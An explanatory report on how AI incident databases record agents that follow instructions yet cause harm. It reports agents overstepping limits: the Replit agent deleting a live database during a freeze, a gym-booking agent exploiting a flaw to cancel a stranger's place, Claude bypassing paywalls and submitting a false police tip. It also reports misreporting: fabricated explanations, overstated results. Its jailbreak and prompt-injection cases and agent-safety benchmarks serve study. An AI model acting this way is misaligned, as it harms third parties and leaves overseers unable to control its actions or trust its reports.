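# Incident databases for AI agents that follow their instructions and cause harm

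## What does it mean for an AI agent to succeed and still cause harm?

An AI incident database collects reports of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Researchers, companies and governments use these databases to learn why the harm happened and how to prevent it. AI agents complicate this work. They are AI systems that take actions towards a goal someone has given them, such as editing files, browsing websites, using accounts and running code. When an agent breaks down or ignores an instruction, the people around it usually have an obvious problem to report. But an agent can also harm someone while doing what its user asked, and its log may then record the task as complete.

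In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted the project's live database during a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out any change to the live system. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of what outsiders know comes from Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent generated one in which it had panicked at empty query results. That explanation deserves little weight, because the agent's output had also ruled out restoring the database with a rollback, yet the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe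 coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

The other case is hypothetical. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that monitors prices and overwhelms a company's API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program requests data from another). The agent sends millions of queries every hour, which degrades the service for everyone else who uses it. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose agent is sending it. The agent's owner may well be getting exactly the price data they wanted.

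The Replit deletion is easy to call a failure. It is harder to say whether the price-monitoring agent failed, and whether its owner thinks there is anything to report depends on the answer.

### Who is involved, and what a database is for

These cases usually involve four roles. The principal is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent follows. The developer builds the model or the agent, while the deployer puts it to work and sets its permissions. A third party is someone whom the agent affects but who neither instructed nor deployed it. One company can fill several roles, as Replit did by both developing and deploying its agent. Lemkin was the principal and also the person who lost his data, so he had good reason to complain. In the price-monitoring case, the principal loses nothing and the agent harms third parties. This also happens in practice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues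 (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents and found that those involving highly autonomous agents included harm to people who had never used the agent.

The case for collecting such reports rests largely on older safety practice. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point to aviation, health care and industrial operations, where investigators collect reports of accidents and near misses, look for root causes in single cases and patterns across many, and then decide what to change. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists further uses: identifying new risks, checking whether safety measures work, and estimating risk for insurers. Patterns across cases can also guide testing. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 cases into 12 recurring kinds of failure and used these to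 develop questions that evaluators should ask about an agent's set-up.

Most of these uses depend on identifying the cause correctly. After the deletion, Replit introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Those remedies are sensible for an agent that ignores a freeze, but they would not help the company whose API is overwhelmed by price queries. If an editor files that case as a software bug, a developer who reads the entry will look for a bug, when the solution may be to change the instruction or the permissions, or to add a limit on queries.

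### The OECD definitions

The definitions that Ezell and colleagues adopt come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

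- injury or damage to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Perset and Aranda call a situation an AI hazard if none of these harms has happened yet but one plausibly could. Hazards include near misses, which are events that nearly caused harm.

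Because the definition says "or", use alone is enough, even if nothing went wrong inside the system. Perset and Aranda broaden the definition further in their notes. "Use" includes uses outside the system's intended purpose and both deliberate and accidental misuse. Financial losses count as harm to property, and a series of small incidents can add up to a serious one. The price-monitoring case therefore becomes an incident as soon as the slowdown costs the API's owner or its customers money. If engineers block the traffic before anyone loses anything, the event is a hazard.

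The definition has therefore formally included harm without malfunction from the start, but such harm is harder to classify on the reporting form that the OECD later built on it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) includes a mandatory question about how the AI system relates to the incident. One answer is "direct cause", which the paper explains as the system being the primary reason for the incident "due to a malfunction or erroneous output". The answers that allow for a system working as intended, including malicious use, operator error and failure to comply with the law, are all listed as indirect involvement. The price-monitoring agent fits neither category well, because it caused the harm directly by sending every query itself, yet did not malfunction. Operator error comes closest, since it includes incorrect configuration and inadequate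 monitoring, but it presumes that somebody made a mistake. People filling in the form can still report the case, because they may select several answers or write their own, but none of the listed answers clearly describes it.

### Three yardsticks for success

Whether an agent succeeded depends on the standard used, and there are at least three: the literal instruction, what the principal meant by it, and what the principal had the right to delegate. Suppose a retailer tells an agent to check a supplier's prices continuously and report every change. The agent queries the supplier's API many times a second, catches every change within moments, and slows the service for the supplier's other customers.

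By the letter, the agent succeeded. "Continuously" is what the retailer wrote and continuous checking is what the retailer got.

The agent probably failed to do what the retailer meant. People leave most of what they want unsaid, and a good assistant fills in the rest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, also makes it better at inferring what the user left out of a request. A retailer who asks for fresh prices presumably does not want to cripple a supplier, and would have accepted a check every few minutes if anyone had raised the matter. But some retailers would not mind the harm as long as they got fresh prices. Whether the agent succeeded by this measure depends on what the retailer wanted, which logs don't record, and once the supplier complains, the retailer has good reason to say it never wanted to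 cause harm.

*SEAM* (2026) measured how often agents cause harm by following an instruction literally. It tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, giving them instructions that did not mention a hazard visible on the screen. Open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 70.9 to 91.6 percent of these tasks when they worked without a reasoning step, and in 17.5 to 51.9 percent when they had one. When the user's instruction included an extra sentence describing the hazard, harmful actions fell to between 1.1 and 22.0 percent, although the pages on the screen were the same. Most of these agents could therefore recognise the harm when the user described it, but failed to work it out for themselves. Proprietary models, which the study reports separately, rarely carried out the harmful action but also left much of the harmless work undone.

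The remaining yardstick is whether the agent stayed within its authority. A principal can only give an agent rights that the principal has. If the supplier's terms allow a thousand queries an hour, the retailer has no right to send a million, so an agent that sends a million exceeds its authority even if it follows its instructions faithfully. If the terms set no limit, the same million queries are within its authority and the agent succeeded. The same run therefore counts as a success by one yardstick, probably not by another, and by the third only if the supplier's terms allow it.

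Authority is also different from access. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, took on an engineer's elevated permissions while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and caused an outage of about thirteen hours in a cloud service in mainland China. The permissions made the change technically possible, but no single engineer could have authorised it or delegated the authority to make it.

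The Replit deletion was a failure by every standard. The instruction forbade changes, Lemkin meant what he said, and the freeze had withdrawn any authority the agent might have had. Cases like this are easy to recognise because the result is the same whichever standard is used.

### Harmful success and its borders

A harmful success is an event in which an agent did what its instruction asked, within the authority it was given, and the result harmed someone. The definition uses the literal instruction and the limits of authority, and leaves out what the principal meant, for two reasons. First, few principals intend to hurt strangers, so a test of intention would classify nearly every such event as a failure and leave the category almost empty. Second, instructions and permissions tend to be documented, while people with a stake in the answer have to reconstruct intentions afterwards.

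Under this choice, an agent that takes a request absurdly literally could pass as successful. To prevent that, "what its instruction asked" has to mean what an ordinary reader would take the words to ask. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) instead defines unintended behaviour as goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome that "deviates from the user's intentions", arising from a harmless instruction without any attack. Its evaluators have to judge what a user would reasonably have expected, and by that standard the price-monitoring agent might well count as misbehaving. The standard is reasonable for laboratory tests, because the experimenter writes the task and can decide what its user wants, but a database editor cannot decide what the user in a reported incident wanted.

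Malfunction is the category closest to harmful success, and the two can look identical from outside. A system malfunctions when it departs from what it was instructed or designed to do. If the retailer had set a limit of one query a minute and a software fault had caused the agent to ignore it, the supplier would have seen the same traffic and suffered the same slowdown, but this would have been a malfunction. If the retailer never set a limit, the agent did as it was configured to do. Chocron and colleagues fairly call their price-monitoring agent "misconfigured", but the word describes how the operator set the agent up and does not show that the agent departed from its settings.

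Plain overreach is also a malfunction. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He had asked only for information, so the purchase did not follow even his literal instruction. They class it as a "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. The Replit deletion is a malfunction too, and the public records largely treat it as one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has the machine-assigned label "lack of capability or robustness". The AI-generated reasoning in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives malfunction as the cause, though it wrongly describes the data loss as permanent.

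An event is not a harmful success if the harm came from an attacker's instructions rather than the principal's, even if the agent also finishes the principal's task and reports that all went well. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or other text that the agent will read, and the agent carries them out. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

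Malicious instructions are harder to exclude, because the principal gives the order and the agent follows it. A fraudster's agent that writes to hundreds of victims and collects their money has succeeded by both the letter of its instructions and the fraudster's intent. It still falls outside the category because nobody is entitled to defraud people, so nobody can delegate the task. Such events are incidents under the OECD definition, as intentional misuse, but the remedies differ. *AI Agents and the Law* notes that alignment training will often lead a model to refuse a malicious principal, who may then try to jailbreak it by finding a prompt that overrides the training. Refusal offers little help with the retailer, whose request was ordinary.

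Many cases fall unclearly between a careless principal and a malicious one. In another hypothetical from Chocron and colleagues, an agent is told to reduce customer cancellations. It finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates until it is harassing people. A company is allowed to coax its own customers into staying, so the early messages could be harmful successes if they distress anyone. It is not allowed to harass them, so at some point the agent exceeds its authorised scope, even though its instruction and method haven't changed. Chocron and colleagues classify operators as benign or malicious by whether they seek the harmful outcome. By that test, managers who read the complaints and leave the agent running because cancellations are down would still be benign.

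## How have agents that followed instructions caused harm?

Few documented events meet the full definition of harmful success, but many more meet part of it. In these cases, the agent pursued its assigned task, someone else was harmed, and the log probably looked ordinary. The cases differ in why following instructions led to harm, and the clearest one predates AI agents.

### An order with no price limit

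On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and traced the sell-off largely to one order (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

A mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in the price of shares it already held. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. the company started an automated selling program. According to regulators quoted by TraderPlanet, a trading website, the program's instruction was to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "but without regard to price or time".

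Traders use rules like this to avoid disturbing the market. The program sells little when few people are trading and more when many are, on the assumption, wrong that afternoon, that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales together with other buyers. The program then responded to rising volume by sending more sell orders, according to CNNMoney's (2010) summary of the findings. Euromoney's *Securities trading* attributes much of that volume to high-frequency traders, who were buying and selling the same contracts because other buyers were scarce. Their trading increased the amount the program had to sell without bringing in new buyers.

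A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ordinary trading comes to B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. The volume in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09 × m × V(t − 1)

because the program sells 0.09 × V(t − 1) contracts. If nobody resells (m = 1), the program ends up selling about 10 contracts for every 100 of ordinary trading. If each contract changes hands 5 times, it sells about 16, and at 10 times it sells 90. Above about 11 the volume never settles, and the selling speeds up until the order runs out.

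The real program finished in 20 minutes. *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, in which Posner summarises a New York Times article, says a sale of that size usually took five hours. The program therefore sold an average of 3,750 contracts a minute instead of 250. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down nearly 990 points, or 9.1 percent, from the start of the day, and some shares traded for a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled trades made more than 60 percent away from earlier prices, so the lasting losses fell on people who had sold at less extreme lows. The program's log would presumably have shown 75,000 contracts sold at the target rate.

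The fund was entitled to sell its contracts, and the program followed its instruction exactly. The case fits the definition of harmful success unusually well, except that a fixed trading rule is not an AI agent. An agent with the same order could have noticed that prices were collapsing, but it would still have been under instruction to disregard prices.

It is hard to show how much of the crash the selling program caused. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a statement from Waddell & Reed, which press reports named as the seller. The company believed that it was one of 250 firms trading E-Minis during the sell-off and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. It also said that the E-Mini had rallied during its trade. The rally is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that ignores price keeps selling whether the market is falling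 or recovering. But the market was already under stress, many others were selling, and Euromoney reports that some traders did not find the official explanation convincing. Anyone who records harm by an agent in a crowded market can easily find out what the agent was instructed to do, but will have the same difficulty working out its share of the damage.

### A criminal order presented as a security test

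Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which the people giving the instructions, unlike anyone involved in the flash crash, meant to cause harm. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) puts the number of targets at about 30. They included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

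The group got past Claude's safety training by presenting its cyberattack as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on its own.

The story was plausible because companies do pay security firms to attack their networks and report the weak points, which is called penetration testing. An agent's instructions, commands and log could look almost the same in a penetration test and in an espionage campaign. The difference is whether the target's owner has agreed to the attack by contract, and the log need not include that contract. The log of this campaign would have shown a series of testing steps marked as done. It might also have included exaggerated results, since Anthropic found that Claude sometimes overstated what it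 had achieved, for instance by reporting login details that did not work.

In the GTG-1002 case, the agent caused harm by following the group's orders, so making it more obedient would not have helped the victims. The case does not count as a harmful success, however, because the group had no right to break into its targets' networks.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers later cyber operations of this kind, which the company disrupted over the previous six months. They were run by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals. For each operation, Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, based on the operation's speed, scale and depth. The same question applies to careless principals. A retailer determined to track a supplier's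 prices might have overloaded the supplier's servers even with an ordinary script.

### Costs that fall on someone else

Andrew Bird built an agent to book popular morning classes at his Melbourne gym. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system for personal AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, the agent discovered that the gym's booking software did not properly check users' permissions, so the agent could book classes outside the normal window and cancel other members' reservations. It then removed another member from a waitlist. When asked to reverse this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place.

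The public records differ on why the agent removed the member. According to the AI Incident Database entry, it did so while testing what the flaw allowed. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) says the agent cancelled the reservation to move its owner up the list. The AI Incident Database entry deserves more weight because one of its two sources is Bird's blog post, while the OECD labels its summary as AI-generated.

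How to classify the case depends on which account is right. If the removal was a test, it was overreach, because Bird had not asked for it and it did not help him. If it moved him up the list, it served the goal he had set, and the agent was succeeding at the instruction as written. The agent exceeded its authority either way, because a gym member can cancel only his own bookings. The case is therefore not a clear example of a harmful success, but the AI Incident Database entry is about as close as a named, public record comes to one in which a stranger lost something because of the principal's errand.

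The other member would have had trouble finding out what had happened. The gym's system may well have recorded an ordinary cancellation, and a log on Bird's side that listed only bookings would not have included the other member.

Even without the security flaw, the agent could have taken places from members who book by hand if it had booked each class in the first second the rules allowed, every week. Every request would have been legitimate. The OECD entry treats denying other members "fair access" as a possible harm, so the legal version might qualify too, though it is hard to imagine anyone reporting it.

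### Agents that keep trying

Agents are useful partly because they don't stop at the first obstacle. If a page fails to load, an agent tries another route. But a denial of access can look much like a technical fault, since in both cases the agent doesn't get what it requested. An agent told what to fetch but not when to give up may treat a paywall as another technical problem.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In other cases, Claude used URL shortening services, which give a web address a second, shorter form, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In each case the agent was still working on a task, and a log of results might have recorded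 only that the data had arrived. Any harm fell on whoever charged for the data or ran the server. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in 2026.

Tests of this tendency can themselves affect people outside the test. This happened in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events involving Trajectory Labs during an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as people want it to). Agents probed Epoch AI's live website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not access private data.

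How to classify these events depends on what the evaluators had told the agents. If they had told the agents to reach a goal by any means, the probing followed the letter of the instruction but still exceeded the agents' authority. If the instruction was neutral, the same requests were ordinary overreach. Either way, Epoch AI was a third party that could see from its server logs what the agents had tried, but not what they had been asked to do. No private data was lost, so the events are closer to near misses than to incidents, leaving aside the time Epoch AI's staff spent on them.

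### Many agents, each doing a little

Agents can also cause harm collectively, even when each one follows its instructions within every limit. Suppose a public website can serve 10,000 requests a minute, and an agent checks it once a minute for a user who wants the latest figures. One such agent has a negligible effect, but 20,000 would bring the site down, even though no principal asked for anything unreasonable and no single log contains anything odd. The flash crash was somewhat similar, because the high-frequency traders' programs were presumably also doing what their owners had built them to do.

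The best-documented parallel comes from crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth it used for image and video downloads had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots also accounted for about 65 percent of its most expensive traffic, because they collect obscure pages that have to come from its main data centres, while people tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps in copies close to its readers. Most crawlers are simpler than AI agents, but they cause harm in the same way, because they collect the pages their operators want while a charity pays for the servers.

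Floods of submissions cause similar harm, but they use up people's time instead of bandwidth. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he blamed a wave of poor reports, many of them AI-generated. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports he received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. An AI system asked to find a flaw and write it up produces a finished report, which a volunteer then has to spend hours disproving. The case is only partly about obedience, because the submitters were mostly people using AI tools and a false report is also a failure of quality.

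There is less evidence about agents themselves. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found agents using aggressive methods to collect public data from government sites, including those of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. Most of the activity fell short of hacking, but agents made two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one against the US Department of Education's civil rights data and one against Canada's national library and archives. The agents were not simply obedient, since they sometimes broke the sites' explicit usage policies. Cable and colleagues found no case in which the agents obtained anything that was not already public.

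The principals' instructions to the agents are unknown. Cable and colleagues reconstructed the activity from two outside services, urlquery.net and the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. The agents' requests went through the archive's feature for saving a page on request, so on a government site they would probably have appeared to come from the archive rather than from an agent. The data shows a great deal of unwelcome traffic with a common purpose, but it cannot show how many principals were involved or whether the traffic slowed a site for anyone else.

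### Visa applications and a false police tip

The Anthropic investigation that found the paywall cases also found agents submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected, but two became known at once: the State Department and the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that one of Anthropic's models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public form, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems. The Philadelphia police had received a false tip about a murder.

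Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions behind the tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. One of the pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips, so the model invented a suitable task and performed it. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

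The model almost succeeded at what the instruction literally said. It had to make up a task that suited the page and carry it out, and submitting a tip suits a tip form. A false tip is arguably "destructive", but the model could plausibly have read that word as meaning deleted files and broken systems. The tip fails the test of authority much more clearly, because Anthropic had no right to send the police invented evidence. The harm was slight because the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

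The visa applications are similar, though their background is less certain. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the agents turned to the real site after practice environments failed to load. If so, the agents filled in a form as instructed, but in the wrong place. Sending it to a government department was outside the authorised scope, so the applications are a borderline case rather than a harmful success. In the Replit deletion, by contrast, the agent broke an explicit prohibition.

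Both events also went unnoticed for months. The first visa application dates from May and the police tip from 18 July, but Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, according to a White House statement that Curi and colleagues reproduce. The delay could have occurred because the logs showed forms filled in and tasks completed, or because nobody was reading them. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. By December it had also revised its evaluation process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

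### Controlled tests

In all these cases, outsiders have to reconstruct what the agent was told to do, what it was allowed to do, or what caused the harm. An experimenter can set the instructions and permissions in advance and observe what causes any harm. Two benchmarks do this for computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen as a person would.

The first is BLIND-ACT, which Shayegani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness*. They use "blind goal-directedness" for a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The benchmark has 90 tasks, which run on a simulated desktop and cover three patterns:

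- the agent fails to take account of the context, such as the content of a file it is about to send;
- the request is ambiguous, and the agent makes a risky assumption instead of asking;
- the goal is contradictory or impossible, and the agent pursues it anyway.

Only the first pattern closely resembles harmful success. In the second, the agent supplies part of the instruction itself, and in the third, it may be impossible for the agent to follow its instructions.

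Shayegani and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview. On average, the agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8 percent of tasks. Another language model judged the runs, and its judgements matched those of human annotators 93.75 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to support the finding that the behaviour was common, but not to rank models with close scores. Prompts telling the agents to consider safety and context lowered the rate, but a substantial risk remained.

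Some agents in the study focused on how to carry out a step and never considered whether they should. Some reasoned sensibly but then acted against their own reasoning. Others recognised a problem but went ahead on the grounds that the user had asked for it, a failure the study calls "request-primacy". This is the closest of the three to ordinary obedience. To show that the agent had recognised the danger, a log would need to include the agent's written reasoning, not just the steps it completed.

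OS-Blind, introduced in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), is larger, with 300 tasks, and closer to the retailer's situation, because the instructions in every task are harmless in themselves. The tasks fall into two groups. In one, the threat is already present in the agent's surroundings, and in the other, the agent's own actions cause the harm. Where the threat is text planted by an attacker, the event would count as an attack rather than a harmful success, so the overall scores mix the two. Most of the agents produced the harmful outcome in more than 90 percent of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73.0 percent.

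Sonnet's rate rose to 92.7 percent when it worked in a system of several agents. Such a system divides a job among its agents, so each sees a fragment that looks innocent. The model also tended to show caution in the first few steps and seldom did so later. This matters in real use, where tasks can run for hours. These results suggest that harm may be hardest to see in the logs of systems where no single agent saw the whole job.

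Both benchmarks tested models that their developers have since replaced, so their percentages describe the systems of 2025, not those of late 2026. The proprietary models in *SEAM* rarely did harm, which is some sign of improvement, but they also left much work undone. The gym case is some evidence against improvement, since it involved Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any Claude model named in the two benchmarks' results.

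Tests like these give a rate, such as 73.0 percent of 300 tasks, whereas the gym case in the incident records is one event out of an unknown number of bookings. Unlike with recorded incidents, experimenters can also repeat a test with a single change, such as a safety prompt or a second agent, to see what caused a difference in the results. However, they choose tasks in which obedience will do damage, and ordinary users do so far less often. A rate of 73 percent on such tasks therefore doesn't show how often real runs cause harm, which could be one in a hundred or one in a million.

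## How do today's AI incident databases find and classify cases?

Incident databases are one place to look for evidence of how often real runs cause harm. The five most relevant here are the AI Incident Database (AIID), AIAAIC, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and the Agent Incident Registry (AIR). All five depend on published accounts, but they differ in who or what decides whether an account counts and in what details are recorded.

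### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document to the AIID, and human editors decide what to do with it. Their rules are in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). Before creating an incident record, an editor has to find:

- a specific event, as opposed to a general risk or trend;
- an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model;
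- a causal link, meaning that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the system;
- actual harm, or a near harm;
- at least one source that supports the essential facts.

None of these conditions requires a malfunction, and the guide explicitly includes negligent and "institutionally produced" harm, so events involving agents that followed their instructions can qualify. The threshold for harm may be a bigger obstacle. Editors normally leave out degraded performance and customer inconvenience unless a source documents a further consequence. In the price-monitoring case, someone would have to show, for example, that they lost a sale because the API was slow.

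Near harm is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only events in which something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot's dangerous movement counts as a near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the movement and shuts itself down.

When a report describes a danger but no event, editors file it as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) says that a backlog of these reports had built up in the review queue within two years of the database's public launch, because they did not meet the definition of an incident, which requires something to have happened.

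Each incident gets one number, and later news stories or lawsuits about it are added to the same record. A separate event may be recorded as a "variant" of a known incident if the same system caused similar harm in a similar way.

The editor then enters a title, a date, the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties, the systems involved and a description of about 500 characters. Editors apply the tag "AI agent systems" only when there is evidence that the system took several consequential steps through tools or delegated authority. They are also supposed to describe the authority it used, such as deleting files or sending messages. There is no field for the agent's instructions.

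Atherton and McGregor suggest three ways of looking at a case. Misuse means that someone deliberately used AI to cause or facilitate harm. Security covers attackers who exploit a weakness or unsafe permissions. Failure means that a system did something harmful "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations". A case in which an agent obeys a careless principal fits none of these well, although an editor could choose failure on the grounds that nobody reasonably expected the harm. The three are aids to analysis, so a case can enter the database without fitting any of them.

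Researchers can also add optional, more detailed classifications. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) names two prominent ones. The first is a taxonomy of harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The second, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, connects a system's intended purpose with the likely technical causes of its failure.

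Incident numbers on the AI Incident Database home page had reached 1697 by mid-September 2026, and the database's page for *Chatbot developers* lists an Incident 1783. The database probably has slightly fewer distinct incidents than its highest number, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicate records.

### AIAAIC

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) is one of only three databases that try to capture public data on AI harms and issues, along with the AIID and the OECD monitor, according to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC's curators work by hand from public sources, and that each record describes either an incident or a controversy. The curators label each record's risks, harms, sector, system and governance, but have no explicit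 field for how an agent came to act.

Its scope is usefully wider than the AIID's because it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. It can therefore include cases like the selling program in the 2010 flash crash. It can also include public disputes in which nobody has established a specific harmful event, so adding its records to the AIID's would mix incidents with disputes.

### The OECD monitor

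At the OECD's incident monitor, software does most of the work that human editors do at the AIID. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that uses data from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".

A small language model, GPT-4o mini, first removes AI-related events that seem to be neither incidents nor hazards under the OECD definitions. A larger model, GPT-4o, checks the remaining events. The models then classify each event's articles individually, and the event gets the most common classification. For example, if two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard even if the models had first classified it as an incident. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and assigns fields such as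 harm type, severity, affected stakeholders and country. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the system chooses based on each outlet's rank in its country.

To avoid counting the same event twice, the software finds the ten summaries already in the monitor that are most similar to each new one, then uses o3-mini to check whether any of them describes the same event. Articles can be added to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. Harm that emerges slowly may therefore be split between records. If investigators need three months to trace a slowdown to someone's agent, for example, their findings may become a new record while the first stays unchanged.

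The OECD monitor is about ten times the size of the AIID. Its search page showed about 17,600 incidents and hazards around September 2026, and another count from about the same time gave roughly 17,000. Many are entries that AIID editors would probably file as issues or leave out, such as September entries on a warning by China's minister of state security about AI threats and a report of agents developing opaque communication in simulated environments. The OECD is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, using the reporting form discussed earlier, which could add cases that no newspaper covered.

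### The MIT tracker

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its cases from the AIID and adds labels to them. It uses a language model to classify each incident by cause and type of risk, based on the AIID's reports. The model also scores the severity of direct and indirect harm in ten categories and estimates how reliable the information is. The tracker therefore has the same counting unit, admission rule and gaps as the AIID.

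MIT states that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is good enough for sorting a large collection, but MIT warns that some classifications will be wrong and asks users to check any pattern they find. The model can only classify what the reports contain, and some reports are more detailed than others.

The AIID's incident pages display labels from MIT's taxonomy. One of them, "intent", is close to this report's subject because it covers whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome "from pursuing a goal". However, "unintentional" fits both an agent that breaks a rule and one that faithfully carries out a careless instruction.

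### One event, from news story to record

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, posted that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) retells his post, and the AIID uses that article as one of three reports for *Incident 1469*. The OECD monitor has a separate entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which covers different parts of the story.

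| Detail | Tom's Hardware | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Routine work in the staging environment | A task in the staging environment | A "routine task" that the agent misinterpreted |
| Its access | Tokens from Railway, the hosting company, worked across all environments | A "broadly scoped" token | Not mentioned |
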